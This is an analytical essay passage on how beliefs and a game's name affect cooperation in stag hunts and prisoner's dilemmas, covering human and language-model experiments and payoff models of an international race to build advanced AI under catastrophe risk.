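The review *Motivated Cognition in Cooperation* reports that people's expectations of others strongly influence whether they cooperate. The stag hunt described earlier shows why. Each player gets 4 if both cooperate, 3 for defecting and 0 for cooperating alone. If the other player cooperates with probability p, cooperating yields 4p on average, so it is better than defecting only if p is above three quarters.

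Suppose North and South are two countries in this game, and both are friendly, meaning they would rather both cooperate than both defect. Neither can be sure the other is friendly, since some countries are hostile and always defect. Say North's evidence justifies putting the chance that South is hostile at 10%. If North expects a friendly South to cooperate, then p is 0.9, cooperating is worth 3.6, and North should cooperate.

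But if North overestimates the chance that South is hostile and puts it at 30%, p is 0.7. Cooperating is then worth 2.8 and defecting is worth 3, so North's best choice, given what it believes, is to defect. If South makes the same mistake, both defect and get 3, although both are friendly and could have had 4 by cooperating.

North can also defect when it is right about what South wants but wrong about what South believes. Suppose North knows that South is friendly, but wrongly thinks that South puts the chance of a hostile North at 30%. North then expects South to defect out of caution, so p is 0 and North defects as well. The mistake that Yang and colleagues found could have the same effect, since a player who thinks that others see life as a contest will expect them to compete.

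The outcome can also seem to confirm the suspicion. If North assumed that a friendly South would cooperate, it must conclude from South's defection that South is hostile. North knows that it defected only as a precaution, and could consider that South did too, but someone with the one-sided beliefs that Roberts and Davidai describe is unlikely to think of this.

Doubt can have the same effect as pessimism. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) presents a model of the prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation depends on what the players believe about each other's altruism and on how well those beliefs hold up if they might be mistaken. The model borrows a formula from robust control, a theory of how to decide when one's own probabilities may be wrong. In the stag hunt, the formula would make cooperating worth

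−θ ln(p·e^(−4/θ) + 1 − p),

where θ is larger the more a player trusts the estimate p. When θ is very large, the value is close to 4p and the player again needs p to be above 0.75. When θ is 4, the threshold rises to about 0.83, and when θ is 1, to about 0.97. A country that puts the chance of cooperation at 80% would cooperate if it trusted that figure, but with a θ of 4 or less it would defect.

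Some people may ignore probabilities altogether. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) supposes that zero-sum thinkers apply maximin or minimax, rules that suit zero-sum games, to games that are not zero-sum. Maximin means choosing the option with the best worst-case payoff, and minimax can mean keeping the rival's best payoff as low as possible. In the stag hunt, both rules lead to defection, which limits the rival to 3. In chicken, with the payoffs used earlier, a maximin player swerves, but a minimax player drives on because this limits the rival to 1 instead of 3. So a person who treats chicken as zero-sum may be cautious or reckless, depending on whether he is protecting himself or holding his rival back.

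### What zero-sum thinkers do

The largest of these studies of behaviour is by the psychologists Patricia Andrews Fearon and Friedrich Götz, who discuss it in UBC Psychology's *New research*. They used data from more than 10,000 people in six countries to study general zero-sum belief, which they call the zero-sum mindset. They found that the mindset was stable over time and discouraged cooperation even when everyone involved would have benefited.

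Andrews Fearon says that people often mistake a zero-sum mindset for competitiveness. Competitiveness is a desire to succeed, while a zero-sum mindset is a belief that one person's success comes at another's expense. Two candidates can compete hard for jobs at a company that has enough openings for both. In the study, people with a stronger zero-sum mindset were more willing to use cut-throat tactics but also more inclined to avoid competitions, which would be odd if they were simply competitive. We therefore can't tell from someone's belief that a contest is zero-sum whether they will fight harder or stay out of it.

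The mindset also seemed to hurt the people who held it. They did worse in games played for real money, and during the Covid-19 pandemic they were more likely to break distancing rules and refuse vaccination. Their incomes also grew more slowly, even after accounting for starting income. That makes poverty a less likely explanation, but people in jobs with poor prospects might hold zero-sum beliefs and have slow income growth for the same reason. Tolkin also cites an earlier finding by Andrews Fearon and colleagues that people with a stronger zero-sum outlook are more likely to read hostility into ambiguous situations, which in the stag hunt means a lower estimate of p.

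*War or Peace?* studied rivalry between countries using a game in which people may attack first because they fear an attack. It paired students from the United States (115), China (106) and Japan (99). Students who saw their country's relationship with another as more competitive attacked people from that country more often. The experiment did not assign these views, so other attitudes, such as dislike, might explain some of the link.

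To test whether zero-sum beliefs affect behaviour, researchers have to change the beliefs. Balietti and Marino-Fages (2026), in *Zero-Sum Views and Support for Redistribution Across Borders*, did this with 2,116 adults in the United Kingdom. Half recalled a time when one person's success required someone else to lose out, and half recalled a time when several people could succeed without harming each other. Participants then imagined themselves as a neighbourhood leader, the head of a technology company and an official in a country with a trade advantage, and chose what to do in each role from options that matched the kind of story they had recalled. Afterwards, those who had recalled someone losing out scored 0.25 standard deviations higher than the others on an index of zero-sum beliefs.

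Participants could then share a £1 bonus with one of four charities that fight poverty abroad. In the group with the zero-sum prompts, 23.7% gave nothing, compared with 16.9% in the other group. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, Balietti and Marino-Fages estimate that the share of donors was 6.9 percentage points lower in the zero-sum group. The average amount given did not differ significantly, but many people left the slider at its starting point of 50p, which made any difference hard to detect. Support for redistribution between countries, migration and economic cooperation was slightly lower in the zero-sum group, but not by enough to rule out chance.

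Balietti and Marino-Fages suggest that zero-sum thinking matters more when a choice immediately costs people money than when they are only giving an opinion. It is unclear how much of the difference in donations the zero-sum prompts caused, because the comparison group wrote about mutual gain, which may have made them more generous. A donation also goes to people who are not rivals and requires no trust that they will cooperate in return, so the result is better evidence about generosity than about arms races.

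The experiment also shows that survey correlations can mislead about cause. Participants with stronger zero-sum beliefs expressed more support for redistribution between countries, as Chinoy and colleagues found for redistribution within the United States. But strengthening those beliefs did not increase support, as it should have if the beliefs caused it. A second treatment told half the participants where their household stood in the world's income distribution. Most had underestimated their position, and the information offset the effect of the zero-sum prompts on donations.

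Even a nonpolitical subject such as sport can make people think in more zero-sum terms. Tolkin asked 1,873 people to write at least 20 words about a memorable sports victory, a sports defeat, a happy event, a sad event or what they had done the day before. Those who wrote about sport scored about a sixth of a standard deviation higher on general zero-sum thinking, whether they had written about winning or losing. Writing about happy or sad events had no significant effect, so the cause was probably thinking about competition rather than mood. Tolkin worries that news coverage that treats politics as a game may have a similar effect. Coverage that treats AI as a race might too, although he did not test this.

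### Governments and companies

The arithmetic of the stag hunt is the same for a student and a head of state, but these studies do not show whether governments and companies misjudge the chance of cooperation as often as the participants did. Tolkin and Balietti and Marino-Fages recruited members of online panels, and the British participants could give away at most £1.

Governments may do better. They have diplomats and intelligence services, they deal with the same rivals for decades, and their officials have to justify their advice to colleagues. Having to justify decisions makes negotiators less likely to assume a fixed pie. In the small-talk experiment, the people who had met the players also guessed best. But national security officials spend their days looking for threats, and in the studies by Roberts and Davidai, feeling threatened made people's beliefs one-sided. Leaders may also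 have reasons to encourage zero-sum beliefs they don't hold. In the model by Gavrilets and Seabright, leaders benefit from gathering like-minded followers, so a speech about a rival's gains is weak evidence of what a government privately believes.

*A test of construct isomorphism of the Belief in a Zero-Sum Game* supports comparing zero-sum beliefs between nations, but a national average describes the citizens who answered the questions, and the few people who decide on a weapons programme or a trade ban may think differently. Andrews Fearon thinks that organisations with a zero-sum mindset may be less willing to collaborate or share ideas. Götz strongly suspects that the mindset harms societies as well as individuals, but he says this research is in its infancy.

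A government may also have good reasons to be suspicious. In the stag hunt, a country loses 3 points by cooperating with a hostile rival (it gets 0 instead of 3) but only 1 point by defecting against a friendly one (it gets 3 instead of 4). A government with good evidence of a 30% chance of hostility is therefore right to defect, even if the rival turns out to be friendly. A critic who calls its suspicion a bias would have to show that the evidence justified a lower figure, which is hard because much of the evidence about a rival's intentions is secret.

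## How the name of a game changes cooperation

A game's name does not change its payoffs. Players who care only about payoffs should play it the same way whatever it is called, but in experiments many people do not. Officials and journalists have called AI development a "race", so it matters whether such a name can change what the competitors do.

### Wall Street and Community

In the best-known experiment, published in 2004 as *The Name of the Game*, Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had American students play seven rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with the same partner for real money. The experimenters called it the Wall Street Game for some pairs and the Community Game for others, and kept everything else the same. In the first round, roughly a third of the players cooperated in the Wall Street Game and roughly two thirds in the Community Game. Over all seven rounds the average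 gap was 34.6 percentage points, according to *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023), which reviews experiments of this kind.

The experimenters also tested whether a player's reputation predicted behaviour. They asked people who knew the students well which of them were likely to cooperate and which to defect. These predictions failed to tell cooperators from defectors, and the predictors expected the game's name to matter far less than it did. A second experiment, with Israeli pilots as players and their instructors as predictors, had the same results. The game's name predicted the pilots' choices better than their instructors did.

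The American experiment had only 48 players. If half played under each name, a first-round gap of a third comes from about eight players. Later experiments were mostly larger, and their results are mixed. The table lists those for which the 2023 review gives an effect size, and a positive difference means more cooperation under the first name. Several of them used a public goods game, a prisoner's dilemma for more than two people, in which each member of a group decides how much money to put into a common pot that the experimenter increases and divides equally.

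| Names compared | Game | Players | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community, Wall Street | Prisoner's dilemma, 7 rounds | 48 | +34.6 |
| Community, Stock Market | Prisoner's dilemma, 1 round | 448 | +18.5 |
| Community, Stock Exchange | Prisoner's dilemma, 1 round | 204 | +10.7 |
| Community, Banker | Prisoner's dilemma, 1 round | 52 | −8.9 |
| Community, no special name | Public goods game, 1 round | 40 | +20.7 |
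| Teamwork, Paying Taxes | Public goods game, 1 round | 528 | +8.7 |
| Community, Stock Exchange | Public goods game, 1 round | 93 | −0.5 |
| Tax Avoidance, no special name | Public goods game, 1 round | 95 | −2.0 |

Across the four prisoner's dilemma experiments, the average effect of the name, weighted by the number of players, is about 15.5 points, less than half the original effect. This average is crude because the experiments differ in length and more than half of the players come from one of them. Still, the name probably has some effect in two-player games, and the first estimate was probably too high. The effect is weaker and less consistent in the public goods games.

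None of the experiments that compared a special name with no special name found a significant difference at the 5% level. The clear effects come from comparing two loaded names, so it is uncertain whether "Community" makes people more cooperative or "Wall Street" makes them less so.

### What players want and what they expect

A game's name could change what players want. Someone who hears "community" may feel more generous, and someone who hears "Wall Street" may feel entitled to look after himself. The name could instead change only what players expect the other player to do. These explanations are hard to tell apart in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, since both predict more cooperation in the Community Game.

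In *Social framing effects*, Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2012) tested whether a game's name changes players' desire to cooperate or their expectations of each other. They first confirmed that people cooperated more in a Community Game than in a Stock Market Game when both players chose at the same time. Then they had the players move one after the other, so that the second player knew what the first had done. If the word "community" made people want to cooperate, second players should still have cooperated more under that name, but the effect vanished. It also vanished when only one of the two players controlled her own action, so that she had no opponent's decision to predict. Ellingsen and colleagues concluded that the name helps players coordinate but does not create a desire to cooperate.

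Expectations can matter in a prisoner's dilemma because players may care about more than money, even though defecting pays more money whatever the other player does. Take the prisoner's dilemma used earlier (2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, 3 and 0 when one cheats the other), and suppose that both players dislike cheating someone who has cooperated, so that the 3 feels like 1.5. The game is then a stag hunt. If p is the chance that the other player cooperates, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 1.5p + (1 − p), so cooperating is better when p is above two thirds.

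A friendly name can lift both players' estimates of p above two thirds, so that both cooperate, and an unfriendly one can push the estimates below it, so that both defect. Either way, each player does what the other expected. The name has no such effect when the players move in turn, because the second player cooperates after cooperation and defects after defection, whatever the game is called. A first player who knows this gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting under either name.

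What a player wants can depend on what she thinks the other player expects. Someone who hates letting people down will be keener to cooperate if she thinks the other player is counting on her, so the name of the game could change what she wants by changing that belief. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) accounted for this in a repeated game in which some players contributed first and others followed. The experimenters recorded what players expected others to do and what they thought others expected. The effect of the name disappeared once they controlled for both kinds of belief.

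In the same experiment, people surprisingly also contributed significantly more in the Wall Street Game than in the Community Game. If names work by changing expectations, this is easier to explain, because a name can suggest different things to different people. An experiment in Germany found slightly less cooperation under "community" than under no special name, and its designers suggested that the word had unpleasant associations for their participants.

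### Evidence that expectations are not everything

The 2023 paper also reports its own experiment, with 188 participants in Zurich. Each participant played under one of four titles: Community Game, Wall Street Game, Environment Game or simply Game. The title appeared throughout the instructions, and participants had to type it in before starting.

Participants first made 15 choices about dividing money between themselves and a stranger, which measured how much they cared about other people's payoffs. Then they played a public goods game in groups of four. Each player had 20 points to keep or put in a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the four. Each player ended with 32 points if everyone contributed everything, and 20 if nobody contributed. But players got back only 0.4 of each point they contributed, so someone who kept all 20 points while the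 other three contributed all of theirs ended with 44.

The name made no clear difference to what people contributed when they played once, or when they stated in advance how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the others. But over ten rounds with changing partners, people contributed more in the Community Game than in the Wall Street Game. Players who cared more about others contributed more, and this link was strongest in the Community Game. In the Wall Street Game, people seemed to set their social preferences aside, and contributions fell steeply over the rounds.

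*Social framing and cooperation* (Bernold, Gsottbauer and colleagues, 2014), an earlier draft of the same study, reports that in the single game, people in the Wall Street group expected the others to contribute 11.67 points on average, while people in the Community group expected 10.56. The theory that "Wall Street" makes people suspicious predicts the reverse. The name had little effect on how people divided money with a stranger, which fits Ellingsen and colleagues' view that the name doesn't change what people want. It is less clear from this experiment that the name changes what people expect in any regular way.

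The dictator game is a cleaner test because only one person makes a decision. That person receives some money and chooses how much to give to another. *Do People Care about Social Context?* (Dreber, Ellingsen and colleagues, 2011) found that dictators did not respond to the game's name, according to *Investigating Dishonesty*. The latter also cites a contrary result from the United States, in which describing the game as a matter of taxes did have an effect. That experiment was designed to remind participants whether they were Democrats or Republicans, so the word "tax" probably had a stronger effect than an ordinary name would.

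The words for the moves seem to matter even when players don't have to predict what a partner will do. According to *Human behaviour through a LENS* (2024), a review of language effects in games, people choosing between an equal and an efficient division of money typically took whichever option the experimenters had called the nice thing to do. In another experiment, one player proposed a division of some money and the other could refuse it, leaving both with nothing. People refused low offers more often when the button described this as "rejecting" the offer than when it described it as "reducing the proposer's payoff". Players can infer what kind of situation they are in from a game's name, such as Community or Wall Street, and how a move will look from whether it is called nice.

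### Games that set the mood for other games

One game can change how people play the next, even without loaded words. *Games as frames* (Ockenfels and Schier, 2019) described all its games in neutral terms and compared two groups. One group thought about stag hunts, in which both players want the same outcome. The other thought about trust games, in which the first player can let the second make a decision, and the second may then take advantage. Nobody learned how anyone else had played until the end.

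In the first study, participants played five games of one type and then predicted what people in an earlier experiment had done. Those who had played stag hunts guessed that 81% had cooperated in a stag hunt, while those who had played trust games as first movers guessed 59%. In the second study, participants estimated other people's behaviour in five games and then played one themselves. In the stag hunt, 74% of participants cooperated after thinking about stag hunts, compared with 45% after thinking about trust games.

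That stag hunt paid each player 11 if both cooperated, 7 for playing safe and 1 for cooperating alone, so cooperating was the better choice if the partner was more than 60% likely to cooperate. Cooperating was worth 8.4 on average in the first group, more than the 7 for playing safe, but only 5.5 in the second. Playing safe was the better choice in the second group because the other players had also just been thinking about betrayal and were less likely to cooperate.

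Players' expectations about each other cannot explain the whole effect. The second player in a trust game decides what to do if the first player has trusted him, so he faces no uncertainty about the first player's choice. Second players honoured that trust 61% of the time after thinking about stag hunts and 37% after thinking about trust games. Ockenfels and Schier took this as a sign that the earlier games changed preferences as well as beliefs.

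### Language models

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, also respond to the words used to describe a game. They were trained on a lot of text about the prisoner's dilemma, so to tell whether a model reacts to the payoffs or the story, a researcher has to hold one fixed and vary the other.

*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) tested the effect of names on four models that played the prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves. When the moves were called Cooperate and Defect, the larger models cooperated nearly every time, even when the researchers changed the payoff values or the description of the task. When the moves were called Circle and Square, all four models played an unsteady mixture of the two. The smallest model cooperated 2% of the time when the prompt named the game and 100% of the time when the same payoffs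 appeared as a neutral task. It apparently defected because it recognised the prisoner's dilemma, not because it had worked out which move had the best payoff. Each model had at most six runs per condition, but a change from 2% to 100% is unlikely to be due to chance.

Some changes of wording also change the moral meaning of a choice. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) prints two instructions with identical payoffs. The first calls the moves "Cooperate" and "Defect", while the second says a player may cooperate fairly or "exploit the other person for personal gain". A model that cooperates more after reading the second has been told which choice is wrong, much as the people in the division experiments were told which choice was nice. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) compares plain, moral and risk-based instructions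 for one set of payoffs, and argues that researchers who use models as stand-ins for people should audit the robustness of their results before making scientific claims.

For *Framing the Game*, Robinson and Burden (2025) had a language model write 100 short stories for each combination of topic, setting and relationship, all meant to be prisoner's dilemmas with the payoffs implied by the story. Three models from 2024 then chose whether to cooperate. GPT-4o cooperated 72% of the time with allies and 44% with enemies. The difference was smaller for Llama 3.3, at 54% and 40%. In stories about allies in fifth-century politics, GPT-4o's rate fell from 98% to 37% when the setting changed from the real world to an imaginary one. Cooperation varied just as much when a model's response identified the situation as a prisoner's dilemma.

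These results are harder to interpret than those with Circle and Square. The stories never state the payoffs, so a model may reasonably assign worse consequences to betraying an ally than to betraying an enemy. Robinson and Burden told the models to ignore future consequences, but it is hard to read about two allied governments without assuming they will meet again. Part of the apparent effect of context may therefore be a sensible estimate of the stakes.

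The largest effect was in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), which asked 82 models to imagine a vote in which every living person must choose A or B. Everyone who chooses A survives, but those who choose B die if fewer than half of all people choose B. When the prompt began by guaranteeing that A is safe, the models chose B in 4.3% of trials. When it instead told them that everyone would survive if more than half chose B, they chose B in 68.8%. The two prompts describe the same rules except in an exact tie. The increase ranged from 10 percentage points for DeepSeek's models to 100 for Mistral's.

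Wang and Zhang treat B as the cooperative choice, but everyone also survives if everyone chooses A. Choosing B helps only people who chose B themselves and would otherwise die. The result is strong evidence that models respond to the order and emphasis of a prompt, but weaker evidence about cooperation, because nobody in this vote needs the others' help to be safe.

Changing a game's context does not always change cooperation much. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) presented a public goods game as a "community project" in which members make investments. Llama 3.3 cooperated as before, and o1-mini contributed somewhat more but still defected much more than Llama. The community version ran only once, compared with five runs of the original, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

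### Stories and numbers in GT-HarmBench

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the tests most relevant to AI competition in *GT-HARMBENCH*. They took about 1,600 risks from a catalogue of AI dangers, had GPT-5.1 turn suitable ones into games such as the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and the stag hunt, and kept 1,535 scenarios. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons while a rival makes the same decision. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limits.

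Each of 15 models played against itself. Overall, 61% of their actions maximised the two players' total payoff. In the prisoner's dilemmas the figure was 47%, ranging from 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98% for Claude Opus 4.5.

Cobben and colleagues then added the numerical payoffs to the stories. In the prisoner's dilemma and chicken scenarios, across the 14 models tested both ways, choices that match a Nash equilibrium became 7.7 percentage points more common and choices that maximise total welfare became 10.6 points less common. Welfare-maximising choices fell by 15 to 30 points in the GPT-5 family and a few other models, but four models hardly changed and Grok 4.1 Fast moved the other way. When the researchers removed the stories and gave only the payoffs of the 490 prisoner's dilemmas, the models chose the equilibrium about 91% of the time on average.

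Adding payoffs to a story changes what a model knows, so a model that cooperates less after seeing them has not necessarily become more selfish. A model that reads a story about autonomous weapons may choose limits on them because it considers civilians and future wars. A table of payoffs between −10 and 10 includes only the two players. If the payoffs cover everything each player cares about, as they are supposed to, then a player who defects in a prisoner's dilemma is making no mistake about its own interests. If they leave out the civilians, the story is the better description. An official who asks a model for advice on an AI agreement could therefore get different answers depending on whether the model is given a briefing note or a payoff table, and the table would not necessarily be the more objective of the two.

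Cobben and colleagues also tried telling the models that the players could communicate or make binding agreements. This generally helped, but in chicken it increased crashes from 6% of games to 26% with messages and 38% with contracts. Models that were told the other side would swerve often drove straight. This is expected from the payoffs, since reassurance makes cooperation more likely in a stag hunt but less likely in chicken.

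### "Race" as a name

If names work mainly through expectations, then calling AI development a race would matter by suggesting that the other side is already racing. In the earlier stag hunt, a country cooperates only if it puts the chance that its rival will cooperate above 75%. Suppose that years of talk about a race lower this estimate by 15 points. A country that would have estimated 85% now estimates 70% and races. A country that would have estimated 60% would have raced anyway, as would one that prefers racing to a mutual pause. The name can change a decision only when the rivals want an agreement and their confidence in each other is near the threshold.

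Calling AI development a "race" may also make holding back look like losing, even if the same decision could be described as testing a system properly before release. Experiments on moral labels suggest that the way an option is described can directly influence whether people choose it, although none of them used the word "race".

Like the studies of zero-sum beliefs, these experiments do not test governments. The participants made small choices, either once or over a few rounds. They also knew the payoffs, so the name gave them no further information about the game. Calling AI development a "race", by contrast, is partly a claim about the payoffs, that there is a prize for finishing first. If a well-informed official uses the word because such a prize exists, a listener who becomes more competitive has learned something about the payoffs and is not just reacting to a name.

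A name could affect people more in real life than in the laboratory, because real payoffs are less certain. Nobody can write down the payoffs of advanced AI with any confidence, and people who don't know the payoffs have more reason to rely on a familiar comparison. In Liberman, Samuels and Ross's study, people who predicted the players' choices underestimated the name's effect even though they knew the players well, so an experienced diplomat's feeling that words make no difference is weak evidence that they don't.

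Just dropping the word "race" might change little, since no experiment in the 2023 review found a significant difference between a loaded name and a plain one. Replacing it with a cooperative name might do more, if both sides hear the new name in the same way. The German participants who disliked the sound of "community" suggest that they may not, and American and Chinese officials have much less in common than the members of one student subject pool.

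## A race in which both sides can lose

A simple model is enough to identify which unknown quantities determine what kind of game the race to build advanced AI is. Two countries, North and South, each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to race (develop AI at full speed) or pause (hold back until it is safer).

Winning has a payoff of W and losing has a payoff of −W. If both countries race, each has an even chance of winning, and if only one races, it wins. Any race, even with only one country in it, has probability p of ending in a shared catastrophe, such as losing control of an AI system. Each country's payoff is then −D instead. If both countries pause, each gets 0.

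Suppose that only North races. With probability 1 − p it wins W, and with probability p it loses D, so on average it gets (1 − p)W − pD. South either loses the race or suffers the catastrophe, and gets −(1 − p)W − pD. If both race, the chances of winning and losing cancel out and each is left with −pD. North's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | South pauses | South races |
|---|---|---|
| **North pauses** | 0, 0 | −(1 − p)W − pD, (1 − p)W − pD |
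| **North races** | (1 − p)W − pD, −(1 − p)W − pD | −pD, −pD |

When p is 0, the payoffs in every cell add up to zero, and the race is a pure contest, as in the most competitive descriptions of it. When p is above 0, the payoffs add up to −2pD if either country races and to 0 if both pause. Both countries then prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, so the game is not strictly competitive. Even a one-in-a-million risk has this effect, although it would hardly give either country a reason to stop.

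### When pausing is the best reply

If South races, North faces the risk of catastrophe whatever it does, and its choice determines only whether it has an even chance of winning or is certain to lose. North's expected payoff is −pD if it races and (1 − p)W lower if it pauses. Racing is therefore the best reply to racing whenever p is below 100%.

If South pauses, North decides whether there is any danger at all. Pausing gives it 0 and racing gives it (1 − p)W − pD, so pausing is better when pD is greater than (1 − p)W, which comes to

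p > W/(W + D).

Below this threshold, racing is a dominant strategy even though both countries would prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above it, each country does best by matching what the other does, so the game is a stag hunt.

Say that winning is worth 10 and that a catastrophe costs 90. The threshold is 10/100, or 10%. North's payoffs at three levels of risk are:

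| Chance of catastrophe | Both pause | North races alone | Both race | North pauses alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 10 | 0 | −10 | Zero-sum |
| 5% | 0 | 5 | −4.5 | −14 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | 0 | −10 | −18 | −26 | Stag hunt |

At 5%, North gains 5 by racing while South pauses, so a promise to pause is not credible unless it can be enforced. At 20%, North would lose 10 by breaking the same promise. But if North expects South to race, it still does better by racing (−18) than by pausing (−26), so two countries that both understand the danger can race anyway.

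An August 2026 forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, uses almost the same model and finds the same threshold. If a catastrophe is 99 times as bad as winning is good, a 1% risk is enough to make a mutual pause stable. The post replies to Hunter Ash, who had argued on social media that the logic of nuclear deterrence does not carry over to AI. A country can own nuclear weapons without firing them. On the view Ash was attacking, however, building a superintelligent AI is the same act as "firing" it, so the loser has nothing left to retaliate with. He concluded that mutual restraint could work only if the chance of doom were "well north of 50%". In the model, the threshold reaches 50% only if a catastrophe is no worse than losing the race.

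The post's title overstates its argument, since the game in its model is a prisoner's dilemma when the risk is low. The threshold also depends on how much leaders want to win. If a leader valued winning at 90 instead of 10, the threshold would rise from 10% to 50%. One reader of the post pointed out that a superintelligent AI might cure ageing, so a leader who expects this could see the race as a choice between dying and living more or less forever. The reply was that most people in government don't think about life extension when they make these decisions, though the heads of AI companies might.

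Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, also call the rivalry between the United States and China a stag hunt, but for a different reason. One country can use an AI model without using it up for others, as with the freely available models of the Chinese company DeepSeek, and both countries would gain from trade and from avoiding a military escalation that neither wants. These common interests are real, but a stag hunt also requires that a country do worse by racing against a cooperative rival than by cooperating with it, which Babic and Wong do not show.

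### How sure each country must be

In the stag hunt, North's choice depends on the probability q that South will pause. Racing improves North's position in the contest by (1 − p)W whatever South does, because it turns a draw into a win against a pausing rival and a defeat into an even chance against a racing one. Pausing spares North a loss of pD, but only if South pauses too. Pausing is therefore better when q·pD is greater than (1 − p)W, or

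q > (1 − p)W/(pD).

With the same numbers, North needs to be completely sure of South when the risk is 10%, 81% sure when it is 12%, 63% sure when it is 15%, and 44% sure when it is 20%.

Game theorists call one equilibrium of a game like this risk-dominant if its strategy is the better bet for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to do either thing. Setting q to one half shows that pausing is risk-dominant only when

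p > 2W/(2W + D),

which here is 20/110, or about 18%. If the risk is between 10% and 18%, a mutual pause is stable once the countries have reached it, but a country with no idea what its rival will do should race.

A player who follows the maximin rule never pauses. A racing country's worst average outcome is −pD, and a pausing country's is −(1 − p)W − pD, which is lower at every p below 100%. Even at a risk of 90%, racing guarantees an average of −81 and pausing only −82. This caution is harmless in a zero-sum game, but here it leads two countries into a race that both expect to end in disaster.

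Fear of losing also matters more in the stag hunt than the threshold suggests. The forum post is right that the cost of losing doesn't affect where the prisoner's dilemma ends, because a country that considers racing against a pausing rival is in no danger of losing. But if losing costs 50 instead of 10 while winning is still worth 10, the confidence that North needs before it pauses rises from 44% to 71% at a risk of 20%. Ash's fear of a rival who builds in secret is therefore a reason to demand more assurance, even where it doesn't turn the game into a prisoner's dilemma.

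In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a side that races alone gets 2 and one that holds back alone gets 0. (The last two payoffs are assigned here in the order their argument requires.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it is more than 11% sure that its rival will. But they also describe a case in which American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of their own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If those leaders think Chinese domination would be as bad as losing control, they will build it. Leaving aside any gain from winning, they would hold back only if they were more than 90% sure that China would too.

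Katzke and Futerman's main argument is that the prize and the danger are linked. A superintelligence could overwhelm every rival only if it improved extremely fast, they argue, and fast improvement would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. In the model, whatever makes W large would therefore also make p large. This is a good reason not to assume a huge prize with a tiny risk, but it does not show which game the countries are playing, because a larger W also raises the threshold. If W rose from 10 to 30 while D stayed at 90, the threshold would rise from 10% to 25%, so the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma even if p rose from 5% to 15%.

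### Other assumptions about the risk and the prize

So far a second racer has added no danger. Suppose that one racer brings a risk of p₁ and two racers a higher risk of p₂. A country that pauses while its rival races then loses the contest but makes the world safer, and pausing is the better reply even to a racer when

(p₂ − p₁)D > (1 − p₁)W.

If the risk is 20% when one side races, the condition holds once the risk with both racing is above about 29%. At 30%, for example, a side whose rival races gets −26 by pausing and −27 by racing too. Pausing is then the better choice whatever the rival does, so this is a harmony game.

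Extra risk from a second racer does not always lead both countries to pause. If p₁ is 5% and p₂ is 20%, a country gets 5 by racing alone, 0 if both pause, −14 by pausing alone and −18 if both race. This is a game of chicken, so each country has an incentive to race early and conspicuously to make the other back down.

How much danger a second racer adds depends on what causes the catastrophe. If each project can go wrong by itself and both run to completion, the total risk is nearly the sum of the two. For independent risks, the condition simplifies to p₁ > W/D, or 11% with the numbers used here, and the game remains a stag hunt only between 10% and 11%. If every project uses the same methods, and these methods are either safe or fatal, a second project adds no risk and the first model still applies.

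Conitzer (2026) compares these two extremes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, a paper on AI systems that design their own successors. In his model, each player gets a benefit of 1 from starting the process and no benefit if the other starts it. Each start causes expected damage r to both players. If the damages from the two players' starts add up, both are better off if both go ahead when r is 1/4, they face a prisoner's dilemma when r is 3/4, and refraining is the dominant strategy when r is 3/2. If the damages don't add up, an r of 3/2 gives a stag hunt. Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies somewhere in between.

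Conitzer illustrates the stag hunt with two tenants who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, and one candle is enough to burn the house down. A tenant living alone would never light one, but a tenant whose neighbour lights candles every evening gains nothing by going without. Conitzer finds it strange that anyone would end up in the equilibrium where both light candles, since not lighting one is the natural default. His best explanation is that the tenants got into the habit when candles were small and safe, and that AI developers may similarly expect each other to press on because they always have.

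The benefits of AI may also be less one-sided than the first table assumes. Suppose a safe superintelligence would bring medicines and economic growth worth 5 to each country, whoever built it. Winning is then worth 15 and losing −5. A mutual race is worth 5(1 − p) − 90p to each country on average, which is positive when p is below about 5%. Below that level the game is deadlock, and neither country wants an agreement. Between 5% and 14% it is a prisoner's dilemma, and above 14% a stag hunt. Two governments that race willingly may therefore be following their interests as they see them, if they think the risk is very small and even the loser will share in the benefits.

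One country may also be ahead. If North has an 80% chance of winning a mutual race, and winning is again worth 10 and losing −10, North prefers the race to a mutual pause when the risk is below about 6%. South prefers the pause, but as Oye pointed out, one player with preferences like North's is enough to rule out a mutual gain from cooperation.

A pause may also end. The model gives a mutual pause the value 0, which assumes that nobody ever builds the dangerous system. If the countries pause for some years and then race at a lower risk, the pause is worth only the improvement in safety. Suppose the risk is 20% now. A pause that lowers it to 15% leaves each country with −13.5, while racing alone now gives −10, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. The pause would have to lower the risk below about 11% for the game to be a stag hunt. AI safety research during the pause therefore affects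 whether the countries keep to it, as well as what happens afterwards.

### Roussel and colleagues' four worlds

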